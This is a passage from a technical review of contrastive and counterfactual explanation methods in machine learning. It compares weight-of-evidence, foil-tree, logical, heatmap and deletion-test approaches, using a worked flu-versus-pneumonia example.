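The similarity score is the number of conditions two rules share, divided by the number of distinct conditions across both. If the rule for the air conditioning has the same two conditions as the rule for the fan and also requires a summer month, the score is 2/3. The program picks the rule whose scores are closest to those of an ideal rule with the best value on every score.

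These factors are plausible, but Herbold and colleagues tested only whether the program worked in four scenarios, not whether it guessed what real users expected. The explanation also lists all the conditions of the rule that ran, including any that the expected rule shares. Choosing the right foil is therefore not enough if the evidence doesn't distinguish the rule that ran from the expected one.

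### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further, arguing that programs should often not recommend anything. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. This is weak evidence about how people would use a program, and Miller expects many to choose whatever takes less work.

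Miller argued for contrastive explanation in earlier work, but here he groups it with Bluster's approach. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for preferring the recommendation to each alternative, but it doesn't give the evidence for the alternatives or compare them with each other. If the recommended diagnosis is flu and a doctor has already rejected it for some other reason, the explanation doesn't help the doctor decide between pneumonia and an allergy.

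In his proposal, called evaluative AI, the program may first narrow the options to a few likely ones, without showing which is most likely. The person then picks a hypothesis, and the program shows the evidence for and against it. The person can repeat this with other hypotheses and makes the final decision.

Miller bases this on research showing that experts tend to come up with a few likely explanations by intuition and then look for evidence about each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

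Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal into practice with the weight of evidence. They compare each hypothesis with all the others together. For the flu patient, weighing each finding separately, the doctor would have these three columns to choose from:

| | Flu | Pneumonia | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | −0.85 | −2.20 | 0.41 |
| Fever | 1.82 | 1.06 | −3.81 |
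| Cough | 1.03 | 0.69 | −1.39 |
| No sputum | 0.05 | −1.13 | 0.24 |

A doctor who selects "allergy" sees that the fever and the cough count against it and that the lack of sputum counts slightly in its favour. The explanation against pneumonia didn't include this information. Because the doctor selects the alternative, the program doesn't need a method for predicting which diagnosis the doctor expected.

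The table is less helpful for choosing between flu and pneumonia. Fever is equally probable under both, but it has a larger weight for flu, so a doctor comparing the two columns would think it favours flu. The weights differ because "not flu" and "not pneumonia" are different mixtures of classes. Miller allows for evidence about one hypothesis against another, and a program could avoid the problem by letting the doctor select two classes to compare.

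Le and colleagues also let the person's own knowledge count. They multiply the weight of each finding by its importance, γ, before adding the results:

total for a hypothesis = Σ γᵢ × woeᵢ

If dense hair in a photograph of skin has a high weight, a doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant will ignore it, which in effect sets its γ to zero. This may improve the doctor's decision, but the new total no longer describes what the classifier did.

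Having many hypotheses is a problem for this approach. Three classes with three findings give nine weights, but a thousand classes would give thousands. Le and colleagues tested their method on people, but with only three classes. Miller's first step, narrowing the options, would help. But if the program kept only the classes at least a twentieth as probable as the top one, it would drop "allergy", the hypothesis the doctor wanted to examine. It should therefore highlight the likely classes and leave the others available.

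*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller accepts this and recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, so it may not suit a doctor with a full waiting room.

### Using visual concepts as evidence

A dermatologist can't weigh thousands of pixels as evidence for or against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines the weight of evidence with visual concepts. The program lets a user upload a magnified picture of a skin lesion, choose one of seven diagnoses and see how much each concept counts for or against it.

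They extract the concepts in two ways. The first finds recurring patterns in a neural network's activations, much as Visser and colleagues did for beagles, and needs no labelled examples. The user chooses how many patterns to look for. These concepts have no names, so they appear as "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". The program marks each one in the uploaded picture and shows five other pictures that contain it.

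The other way starts from 12 concepts that dermatologists already use, such as a blue-whitish veil or irregular streaks. The main set of pictures doesn't have labels for these concepts, so Le and colleagues take examples from a second set. For each concept, they use 50 pictures that contain it and 50 that don't to find the direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups. How far a new picture's activations lie in that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. The user can dispute a named concept, but the explanation can't include evidence outside the 12.

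In both versions, a weight-of-evidence model replaces the network's final layer and uses the concepts as its findings. The weights therefore describe the new classifier correctly, but they don't explain the original network's predictions.

The replacement lost little accuracy. On 140 test pictures, the best of three networks had an average F1 score of 80.3, where 100 means finding every case of each disease with no false alarms. The score was 80.6 with eight unnamed concepts and the weight of evidence, and 79.5 with the 12 named concepts. Seven unnamed concepts were enough to match the original network, which used 2,048 features, but with five the score fell to 73.2.

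These scores show only that the diagnoses are about as accurate as before, although Le and colleagues conclude that the evidence is accurate. A concept may help to predict melanoma and still mean nothing to a dermatologist, and no dermatologists had tested the program. Le and colleagues also balanced the training data to 1,000 pictures per diagnosis. The program therefore treats melanoma and ordinary moles as equally common, and the doctor has to supply the base rates.

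### When the evidence persuades people of a mistake

Letting the person choose the alternative can make a wrong prediction more convincing. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their explanations were especially persuasive when they gave reasons against an answer the participant had just given. Koopman and Renooij include the sufficient explanation to persuade, and they calculate it the same way whether or not the prediction is correct.

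Evaluative AI is supposed to avoid this by making no recommendation, but its evidence comes from the same classifier. Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. For one high-priced house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium".

Suppose the flu patient's recorded fever was an error from a faulty thermometer, and the doctor was right to expect an allergy. An explanation against pneumonia wouldn't include the fever, so it would give the doctor no new reason to abandon the allergy diagnosis. An explanation against an allergy would include the fever as strong evidence and might well change the doctor's mind. But it would also show the doctor that the prediction depends on the fever. If the doctor took the temperature again and corrected the record,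 the program would give an allergy a probability of 0.82.

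## The case for stating what would change the prediction

Correcting the thermometer error changed the program's prediction from flu to an allergy. Some researchers think this kind of result is the best explanation a doctor can get. They would answer "why not an allergy?" with the smallest change to the patient's record that would have made the program predict one. The doctor doesn't have to interpret a weight or a heatmap, and can check the answer by typing in the change.

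Discriminating evidence describes the actual input, such as this patient's lack of sputum, which favours flu over pneumonia. A counterfactual explanation describes a different input, in this case a patient who does have sputum, and such a patient may not exist. The next table shows what the flu program does when one finding changes. Its last column gives the proportion of patients who have that combination of findings, according to the program's probabilities.

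| Change | Flu | Pneumonia | Allergy | Proportion of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 21.8% |
| Sputum added | 0.30 | 0.70 | under 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Fever removed | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 13.6% |
| Cough removed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 6.3% |

Removing the cough makes an allergy 14 times as probable as before, but the prediction is still flu.

An untargeted search accepts any new class, while a targeted search must reach a specified one. For this patient, an untargeted search finds two changes of equal size, adding sputum and removing the fever. If it breaks the tie by choosing either the more confident new prediction or the more common kind of patient, it selects removing the fever. A doctor who wanted to know why the program predicted flu rather than the runner-up would then get an answer about the third class.

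The usual targeted version, which *ReasonX* (2026) traces to Sandra Wachter and colleagues, looks for the changed input x′ that is closest to the original x and has the chosen class y′:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

### Pertinent positives and negatives

Dhurandhar and colleagues designed the contrastive explanations method for neural networks. It runs an untargeted search for pertinent negatives, which are features that must be absent for the network to make its prediction. In a picture of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the 3 into a 5.

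The search looks for a change δ that minimises

c × f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

f(δ) = max {score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ}

The term f falls as another class overtakes the original one, and stops falling once that other class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the change small and confine it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar pictures badly, so the last term penalises changes that make the picture unrealistic.

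Because f uses the highest score of any other class, the search moves toward the nearest class boundary. In one test, a network had rated an invoice as medium risk, so the search could have changed the rating to low or high. It changed the rating to high because that took a smaller change to the invoice, and the pertinent negative was that the vendor wasn't on a list of forbidden parties. This doesn't explain why the invoice wasn't rated low, which is what someone who had expected a low rating would want to know.

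Pertinent negatives can only add features, so for the flu patient the method could find that adding sputum would change the diagnosis, but not that removing the fever would. The added sputum happens to answer the question about the runner-up, but a doctor who asked about an allergy would get nothing useful.

The method also finds a pertinent positive, the smallest part of the input that gives the same class when everything else is absent. For the flu patient, this is the fever, since the classifier still predicts flu, with probability 0.77, for a patient with only a fever. From the pertinent positive and the pertinent negative, the doctor learns that the fever and the lack of sputum matter to the prediction, but not which disease each of them rules out.

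### Foil trees

van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, fix the foil before they search. Their method works for any classifier:

1. Take the predicted class as the fact, and choose a foil.
2. Collect or generate examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the input, and label them with the classifier's own predictions.
3. Train a small decision tree to separate the foil from all the other classes.
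4. Find the leaf of the tree that contains the input, and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil.
5. Remove the conditions the two leaves share. The remaining conditions are the explanation.

Suppose a decision tree for pneumonia tests first for fever and then for sputum. The flu patient's leaf and the pneumonia leaf share the same result for fever, so they differ only in the result for sputum.

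All the reported tests used the second most probable class as the foil. van der Waa and colleagues warn that this may not be the contrast the user wants, and suggest asking the user for the foil or learning it from feedback. The second most probable class is also the default in the accompanying software, Robeer's *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (2018), but users can name another foil. In the software's example, a classifier predicts the iris species *setosa* instead of *versicolor* because the sepal is at most 6.517 cm long and the petal at most 0.868 cm wide.

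On three small datasets, with four kinds of classifier each, the explanations had 1.33 conditions on average. The trees usually but not always agreed with the classifiers (average F1 score 0.93), so making the stated change will sometimes fail to produce the foil. On the diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. The wording can also be wrong, as in a sample dialogue in the paper that lists the narrow petals and wide sepals of *setosa* as what the flower would need to be *versicolor*.

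### Minimal changes in logic

Logicians have made "smallest change" exact, without approximating the classifier. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, define two kinds of feature set for an input v that a classifier κ puts in class c:

- A set X is a sufficient reason if κ(x) = c for every input x that matches v on the features in X.
- A set Y is a contrastive explanation if κ(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that matches v on all the features outside Y.

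Both sets must be minimal, as in Koopman and Renooij's explanations. The second definition lets the features in Y take any value and requires that some combination of values gives another class. Replacing κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = c′ targets a specific class c′.

For the flu patient, the contrastive explanations are {fever} and {sputum}, and the only sufficient reason is {fever, sputum}. A sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise the prediction could change while every feature in the sufficient reason stayed the same. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition, called minimal hitting sets, and the contrastive explanations are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some explanation of one kind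 if and only if it belongs to some explanation of the other, so the cough, which is in no contrastive explanation, is in no sufficient reason either.

The duality between contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons is useful in practice. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list every contrastive explanation for a decision tree in polynomial time, which is not possible for sufficient reasons. For other classifiers, going from one kind to the other requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard. But *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do this in practice, often faster than they could find a smallest sufficient reason directly.

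A minimal change isn't always the best guide to the reasons for a prediction. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two rules. A bird is a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with webbed feet and a pouch is therefore a pelican. The smallest change that makes it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird, because it already has a white body and webbed feet. The shortest reason for being a seagull is having no pouch, being small and having a grey wing, but this bird would need three changes to meet those conditions.

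Geibinger and colleagues define finding the smallest difference and finding how the shortest reasons differ as separate problems, and prove that simplified versions of both are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Such problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed answer can require solving a hard problem. The case studies used decision trees only three or four levels deep to classify irises, wine and glass, and in all three, the explanations under both definitions changed the same features.

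### Any other class, or a named one

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give an example where the changes needed depend on the target class. A program sorts patients into disease types 0, 1 and 2. One patient has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the program predicts type 2. Changing only the blood pressure, to normal, changes the prediction to type 1. To get type 0, at least two of the three findings have to change, for instance to a negative scan and a low heart rate.

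They answer "why not type 0?" by merging types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and asking what would take the patient out of it. Merging classes also shortens the sufficient reasons for the flu patient. The lack of sputum is sufficient for "not pneumonia", whatever the other findings are, and the fever is sufficient for "not allergy". Koopman and Renooij's method cites both findings in each case.

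Zhang and Darwiche answer such questions exactly by first translating the classifier into a logical formula. On 554 test problems, with a limit of four hours each, their program finished 492 and the previous best method finished 166. One problem took the older method more than three hours and their program 12 seconds. The comparison used only two-class networks because the older method can't handle more classes. The example of the patient with three disease types has only 18 possible inputs, so it provides little evidence about speed. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with a measure of how interconnected the network's variables are.

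Sometimes the foil that matters is the most dangerous class, rather than the runner-up or the class somebody expected. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, consider a network that reads traffic signs. For one picture of a stop sign, the nearest other class is "No Passing", a fairly harmless mistake, while mistaking the sign for "60 kph" could kill someone. Their program ranks the pixels by their influence on the choice between "Stop" and "60 kph". It then finds the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by a set amount without the score for "60 kph" reaching the score for "Stop", and proves that this holds for every such change.

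This is a semifactual, an "even if" statement instead of an "if only" one. For example, the flu program would predict flu even if the patient had no cough. The proof for the stop sign covers only the named class, so "No Passing" could still overtake "Stop" within the same limits.

### Impossible changes, rival answers and unrealistic inputs

The smallest change that would alter the prediction may be one that nobody can make. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the examples of telling someone to become younger, or to get more education while their income stays the same. Excluding such changes may leave no counterfactual at all, as *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out.

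Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues reply that a program should recommend actions and use a causal model to predict their effects, such as the effect of more education on income. This requires a lot of causal knowledge. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that knowing an action's average effect is generally not enough, and that one has to infer its effect on the particular person, which is harder.

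How serious the objection is depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants a different decision, so the change has to be possible. A doctor wants to understand the program, so the change only has to be made to the patient's record. It is easy to confuse a change to the record with a change to the patient's illness. A drug that lowers the flu patient's temperature would make the program predict an allergy, but the patient would still have flu.

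Another objection is that many different changes may be equally small. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals that differ significantly. It proposes pooling the results of several methods and discarding any explanation if another is better on some criterion and at least as good on the rest. People then choose among the remaining explanations.

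Pooling works badly if nobody has named a foil. Removing the flu patient's fever is as small a change as adding sputum, gives a more confident prediction and describes a more common kind of patient. A program that filters by these criteria discards the sputum change, and with it the only one-step answer about pneumonia. The program therefore needs a foil before it filters.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that no procedure can produce one counterfactual that suits everyone, and recommends letting people query the model repeatedly. The doctor could then ask about pneumonia and afterwards about an allergy. Repeated querying also creates privacy risks, and people who want to contest a decision may not know which evidence is relevant.

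Finally, the changed input may not resemble any real case. Dhurandhar and colleagues' method uses an autoencoder to address this. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) instead uses a real case, the most similar training example whose label differs from the prediction. However, that example may differ from the input in many ways at once, and the classifier might not assign it that label.

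A more drastic approach is to change the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models so that their counterfactuals are more realistic. A measure of implausibility fell by about 10% on three real tabular datasets but did not change significantly on two others. The method may be worthwhile for a new model, but it can't explain one that a hospital already uses.

Researchers now measure realism alongside the older criteria. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, scoring whether each change alters the prediction as intended, how large it is, how many features it involves and how typical the result is of the data.

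### Altered molecules

Chemists can make realistic changes to a molecule by swapping parts of it. *Contrastive explanations for machine learning predictions in chemistry* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) studies classifiers that predict whether a compound acts selectively on one of two related dopamine receptors or on both. Drug designers want selective compounds because the receptors have different functions. The classifiers were about 80% accurate.

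To explain a prediction, a program replaces either the molecule's core or one of the groups attached to it with parts from known compounds. It runs the classifier on each altered molecule and measures the shift towards a chosen foil as the drop in the predicted class's share of the two classes' combined probability, as Jacovi and colleagues did for masked words. A shift can be informative even if the prediction stays the same, and it depends on the foil. For the flu patient, adding sputum gives a shift of 0.60 towards pneumonia. Removing the fever gives a shift of 0.83 towards an allergy but none towards pneumonia, a difference that an untargeted search misses.

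New cores usually changed the prediction little, though a few shifted it a lot. New attached groups had smaller effects. The classifier had labelled some compounds that selectively target the D4 receptor as non-selective. The new cores that moved these predictions furthest towards the correct class all contained piperazine, a ring with two nitrogen atoms, linked to another nitrogen-containing ring. Piperazine occurred in 65% of the D4-selective compounds in the data and 43% of the non-selective ones. The classifier had apparently learned to associate selectivity with this structure and missed selective compounds that lacked it.

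Lamens and Bajorath checked that the altered molecules were about as similar to the training compounds as the test compounds were. When they retrained the classifiers on random labels, the original shifts disappeared. These checks support the claim that the shifts reflect what the classifiers learned, but they do not show that the altered molecules would behave as predicted. Lamens and Bajorath report no test of whether the explanations help other chemists.

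### Edited patient records

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses changed inputs to improve a diagnosis as well as to explain it. Several copies of a language model play medical specialists who discuss a written case. Each specialist edits the case, for example by negating, replacing or inserting a finding, and measures the resulting fall in the probability of its diagnosis, called the Counterfactual Probability Gap. The specialists use these measurements in their discussion, and if they can't agree, another copy of the model decides.

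The gap concerns a single diagnosis rather than the choice between two. For the flu patient, it would be 0.73 for removing the fever, 0.59 for adding sputum and 0.12 for removing the cough, so the fever ranks first whichever alternative diagnosis the doctor has in mind.

You and colleagues tested seven language models, most of them small, on three sets of cases. Their system had the highest average accuracy with every model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 39.0%, 13.2 percentage points higher than when the model was simply asked to reason step by step. When they removed the editing step, accuracy on 30 randomly chosen cases fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of six cases.

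Two physicians who co-wrote the paper compared 12 pairs of explanations. They trusted the system's reasoning more in 66.7% of comparisons and the step-by-step reasoning more in 16.7%. They found factual errors in 37.5% of the system's explanations. The accuracy results are stronger evidence. They show that editing cases helps the model reach the right diagnosis, but not that the edits help a doctor understand it. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

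## Does the explanation describe the classifier correctly?

The two physicians who compared explanations in the study by You and colleagues could judge whether the reasoning made medical sense, but not whether it described how the language models had reached the diagnosis. Their approval is evidence that the explanations were plausible (they looked sensible to a person), but little evidence that they were faithful (they described what the classifier did).

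Whether an explanation describes the classifier correctly also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is true. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a medical program that predicts a high risk of some disease and cites a high value in the patient's blood test. The patient tries to lower the value, but the program would have made the same prediction with a low one. The patient may really be at risk, and the explanation was convincing, but it was wrong about the program. In the opposite case, the explanation that highlighted snow was right about the classifier that told wolves from huskies, even though snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf.

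Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of measuring explanations without human judges. They point out that a person who sees an odd explanation can't tell whether it correctly describes a flawed classifier or incorrectly describes a sound one. Tests that compare a heatmap with regions marked by experts have the same problem. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, such a test gives a heatmap that wrongly highlights the animal a higher score than one that correctly highlights the snow.

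### Deletion tests

A deletion test works without an expert: a program deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures the probability of the predicted class. If those features mattered, the probability should fall quickly. For an image, the program deletes pixels in order, starting with the brightest in the heatmap.

This works for supporting evidence, but a fall in the probability of one class doesn't show which class gained. The flu program can treat a deleted finding as unknown by leaving it out of the multiplication:

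| Finding deleted | Flu | Pneumonia | Flu's share of the two | Flu × (1 − pneumonia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.90 | 0.802 |
| Fever | 0.610 | 0.068 | 0.90 | 0.569 |
| Cough | 0.864 | 0.096 | 0.90 | 0.781 |
| No sputum | 0.744 | 0.248 | 0.75 | 0.559 |

A test that measures only the probability of flu scores an explanation higher if it ranks the fever first than if it ranks the missing sputum first. But deleting the fever leaves flu nine times as probable as pneumonia. A correct explanation of why the program chose flu rather than pneumonia would therefore fail this test.

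Xie and colleagues therefore test their two-stage heatmaps, which contrast each class with the others in its cluster, with a contrastive score. For a class c and its competitor c′, it is

s = P(c) × (1 − P(c′))

The score falls if the class becomes less probable or its competitor more probable. The network gave the photograph a probability of 0.839 for "cello" and 0.021 for "violin", so the score starts at 0.839 × 0.979 = 0.821. Suppose that deleting some pixels halves the probability of "cello" to 0.42. If the lost probability all goes to the guitar classes, the score is 0.42 × 0.979 = 0.41. If it all goes to "violin", the score is 0.42 × 0.56 = 0.24.

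The second result is better, as it should be, but the first also counts as a large success even though "violin" gained no probability. The last column of the flu table has the same weakness. There, the missing sputum scores only 0.01 higher than the fever, even though the fever doesn't help to choose between flu and pneumonia. Jacovi and colleagues, working with masked words, used one class's share of the two classes' combined probability, and this measure clearly separates the findings.

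### Results on 10,000 images

Xie and colleagues turn the score into two metrics. Both use only the salient pixels, those at least half as bright as the brightest in the heatmap. Write n for the number of pixels in the picture, m for the number of salient ones and s(r) for the score after deleting the first r − 1 pixels:

Contrastive area = (1/n) × [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(m)]

Weighted drop = [s(1) − s(m + 1)] / log₂(1 + max(m, τ)/τ)

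A small area means the score fell quickly. When comparing heatmaps, the program calculates the area using the smallest m among them. The second metric is the total fall in the score, with a penalty for heatmaps whose salient pixels exceed τ, set at 5% of the picture.

For "cello" against "violin", the two-stage heatmap had 2,377 salient pixels, an area of 0.023 and a weighted drop of 0.505. The separate Grad-CAM heatmap had 12,402 salient pixels, an area of 0.033 and a weighted drop of 0.309. If the picture had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, deleting everything salient cut the score by about 0.79 for the separate heatmap and 0.51 for the two-stage heatmap, and the separate heatmap's weighted drop was smaller only because the penalty divided the 0.79 by 2.6. Xie and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that too many salient pixels distract people. That is a reasonable concern about readers,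 but it doesn't help judge whether the heatmap describes the network.

They ran both metrics on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, explaining up to five classes in each. The table shows the averages for ResNet50, an image classifier, with two methods of making the underlying heatmaps. The second method, RISE, runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the picture.

| | Area, Grad-CAM (lower is better) | Weighted drop, Grad-CAM (higher is better) | Weighted drop, RISE (higher is better) |
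|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heatmaps | 0.00754 | 0.0684 | 0.0819 |
| One stage, multiplying by an inverse | 0.00768 | 0.0522 | 0.0701 |
| One stage, subtracting | 0.00719 | 0.0701 | 0.0835 |
| Two stages, subtracting | 0.00578 | 0.0821 | 0.0897 |

One-stage subtraction reduced the area by only 5% compared with separate heatmaps, and the two-stage method reduced it by 23%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right competitors. According to the paper's discussion of these results, multiplying works better than subtracting, but in its tables subtracting does better on both metrics, with both networks and both kinds of heatmap. Multiplying often did worse than using no contrast.

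The choice of underlying method mattered about as much as the contrast. Separate RISE heatmaps had almost the same weighted drop as two-stage Grad-CAM heatmaps (0.0819 against 0.0821).

### Deleting concepts

Visser and colleagues used deletion tests to evaluate their contrastive concept importance, which divides the margin between two logits among visual concepts. For 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, they removed the two top-ranked concepts and measured how far the margin moved in the expected direction. They did the same with two random concepts and with the two that ordinary importance ranked highest.

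The contrastive ranking moved the margin further than the random one. Its advantage over the ordinary importance ranking was clear mainly for concepts that supported the foil. This makes sense because a concept that strongly supports "beagle" over "foxhound" will often rank high for "beagle" anyway, but an ordinary ranking cannot show that a beagle concept favours the foxhound.

One way to remove a concept is to set its amount to zero and rebuild the network's activations from the other nine concepts, but the rebuilding is only approximate. The other way avoids rebuilding by subtracting the concept's direction from the original activations. Visser and colleagues report that the scores kept their order and direction with both methods.

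The rebuilding version is a weak test because only a linear layer follows the rebuilt activations. In any such network, removing a concept from them changes the margin by exactly the concept's importance score. The results for the 202 pairs come from the subtracting version, where concepts can overlap and the outcome isn't fixed in advance.

A further test checked whether the removed concepts affected only the choice between the two classes:

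specificity = change in pair's margin / (change in pair's margin + change in group's margin)

The group's margin compares a broader category, such as dogs, with all the other classes. A specificity near 0.5 means that removing the concepts affected the pair's margin and the group's margin about equally. For beagles and foxhounds, specificity was lower against close categories such as dogs, so the concepts that best separated the two breeds also helped the network recognise dogs. With more distant foils, removing the concepts had an effect more specific to the pair. This pattern held across 12 target classes.

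### Do the explanations for two classes differ?

A class-sensitivity test measures how much a method's explanation of an input changes when the class changes. The online version of the review, hosted by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), calls this output contrastivity. Researchers have used distances, rank correlations or measures of image similarity to compare explanations for the most probable class with those for the least probable class or a random one. These are easy tests, because a method might give different heatmaps for "screwdriver" and "elephant" but near-identical ones for "screwdriver" and "syringe", as Grad-CAM did.

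Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compare the heatmap for the predicted class with the heatmap for the runner-up. They calculate what proportion of the brightest 5% of pixels the two heatmaps share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each of four networks and kept those that the network classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that people may most want explained.

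Their own method, CASE, starts from the gradient for the predicted class. It removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. The other five methods are Grad-CAM and its relatives, none of them contrastive:

| | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
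| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The result depends on which network layer the method uses. On DenseNet, every method passed with the last convolutional layer. When Williamson and colleagues used the final normalisation layer instead, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

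Passing this test proves little on its own. Two random heatmaps would share 5% of their brightest pixels on average, far below the 50% limit, so a program that generated heatmaps at random, without using the network, would pass. Contrastive methods can also pass by construction. If a program subtracts one class's heatmap from the other's and sets negative values to zero, its heatmap for "screwdriver" over "syringe" can never overlap with its heatmap for "syringe" over "screwdriver". CASE has a similar advantage. With one contrast class and the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2), it would produce (1, −1) and (−0.4, 1.2), which point in largely opposite directions even though the gradients point in similar ones.

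Failing a test of output contrastivity doesn't prove that an explanation is faulty either. If the handle and the shaft strongly raise both logits, two near-identical heatmaps describe those logits faithfully, though they don't explain why the classifier chose one class over the other. Dembinsky and colleagues list output contrastivity under plausibility rather than faithfulness, which seems right.

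Williamson and colleagues added a deletion test, which blanked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On VGG, CASE (0.132) did significantly worse than LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but its fall in the table, 0.102, is smaller than CASE's.

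They explain the losses by noting that the regions that separate two classes aren't always those whose removal lowers confidence most. The flu patient's sputum is an example. For the same reason, this test, which measures only confidence in the predicted class, can't show whether the regions CASE highlights are the ones that separate the classes. They didn't compare CASE with the heatmaps of Xie and colleagues or any other contrastive method.

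### Descriptive accuracy

For classifiers with a limited number of features, it is possible to check each statement in an explanation separately. Albini and colleagues define three forms of what they call descriptive accuracy:

- Naive: for every feature in the explanation, some change to that feature alone must change the probability of the class.
- Dialectical: if the explanation counts a feature in favour of the class, changing it to any other value must lower the probability. If it counts a feature against the class, any change must raise it.
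- Structural: if the explanation links two variables, the classifier must contain that link. This applies only to classifiers with a known structure, such as Bayesian networks.

They prove that LIME and SHAP can violate the first two, and found frequent violations in experiments. In one small example, a classifier predicts a "problematic external event" from four yes-or-no facts about the economy. SHAP gave a currency devaluation a small positive score of 0.03, but the classifier's probability was 0.60 with or without the devaluation. The currency matters only when the housing market is weak and there is no run of bad news, and neither condition held here. SHAP's average includes situations where both conditions hold, so the score was positive.

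The SHAP score arguably describes this average correctly, but a reader who sees "devaluation: +0.03" will probably think that the devaluation made a difference in this case.

These definitions concern the probability of one class. For the flu patient, an explanation that lists all three findings in favour of flu satisfies the dialectical form, since changing any of them lowers the probability of flu. We can extend the definitions to a named foil by replacing the class probability with the odds between the two classes. For flu against pneumonia, only the missing sputum then passes. The fever and the cough fail even the naive form, because changing them leaves the odds at nine to one.

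### Does the method give the same answer twice?

LIME relies on random samples, so it can explain the same prediction differently each time it runs. Conti and colleagues measure this variation with the weight of evidence, where the hypothesis is that a given set of features is the relevant one. They run LIME repeatedly on one input and count how often its top features are exactly those in the set.

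Suppose that the hypothesis names three features and that 40 of 50 runs agree with it. The estimated probability is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Each feature has a prior probability of 1/2 of being relevant, so the hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7. The weight of evidence is the log of the ratio of these odds, ln(4 × 7) = 3.33. The weight is infinite if all 50 runs agree and minus infinity if none do.

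The meaning of the result depends on where the hypothesis comes from. If it comes from the average of the runs, the test measures stability. SHAP gave the same features in every run for all 50 patients from a diabetes dataset, and LIME did so for only 5. A program that always named the same three features, whatever the classifier did, would also get a perfect score.

If the hypothesis comes from domain knowledge, the test is closer to a test of plausibility. Historians of the Titanic would expect sex and passenger class to explain who survived. SHAP always identified these two features for 23 of 50 passengers and never for the other 27. The result for those 27 isn't necessarily an error, since a classifier may rely on age for some passengers.

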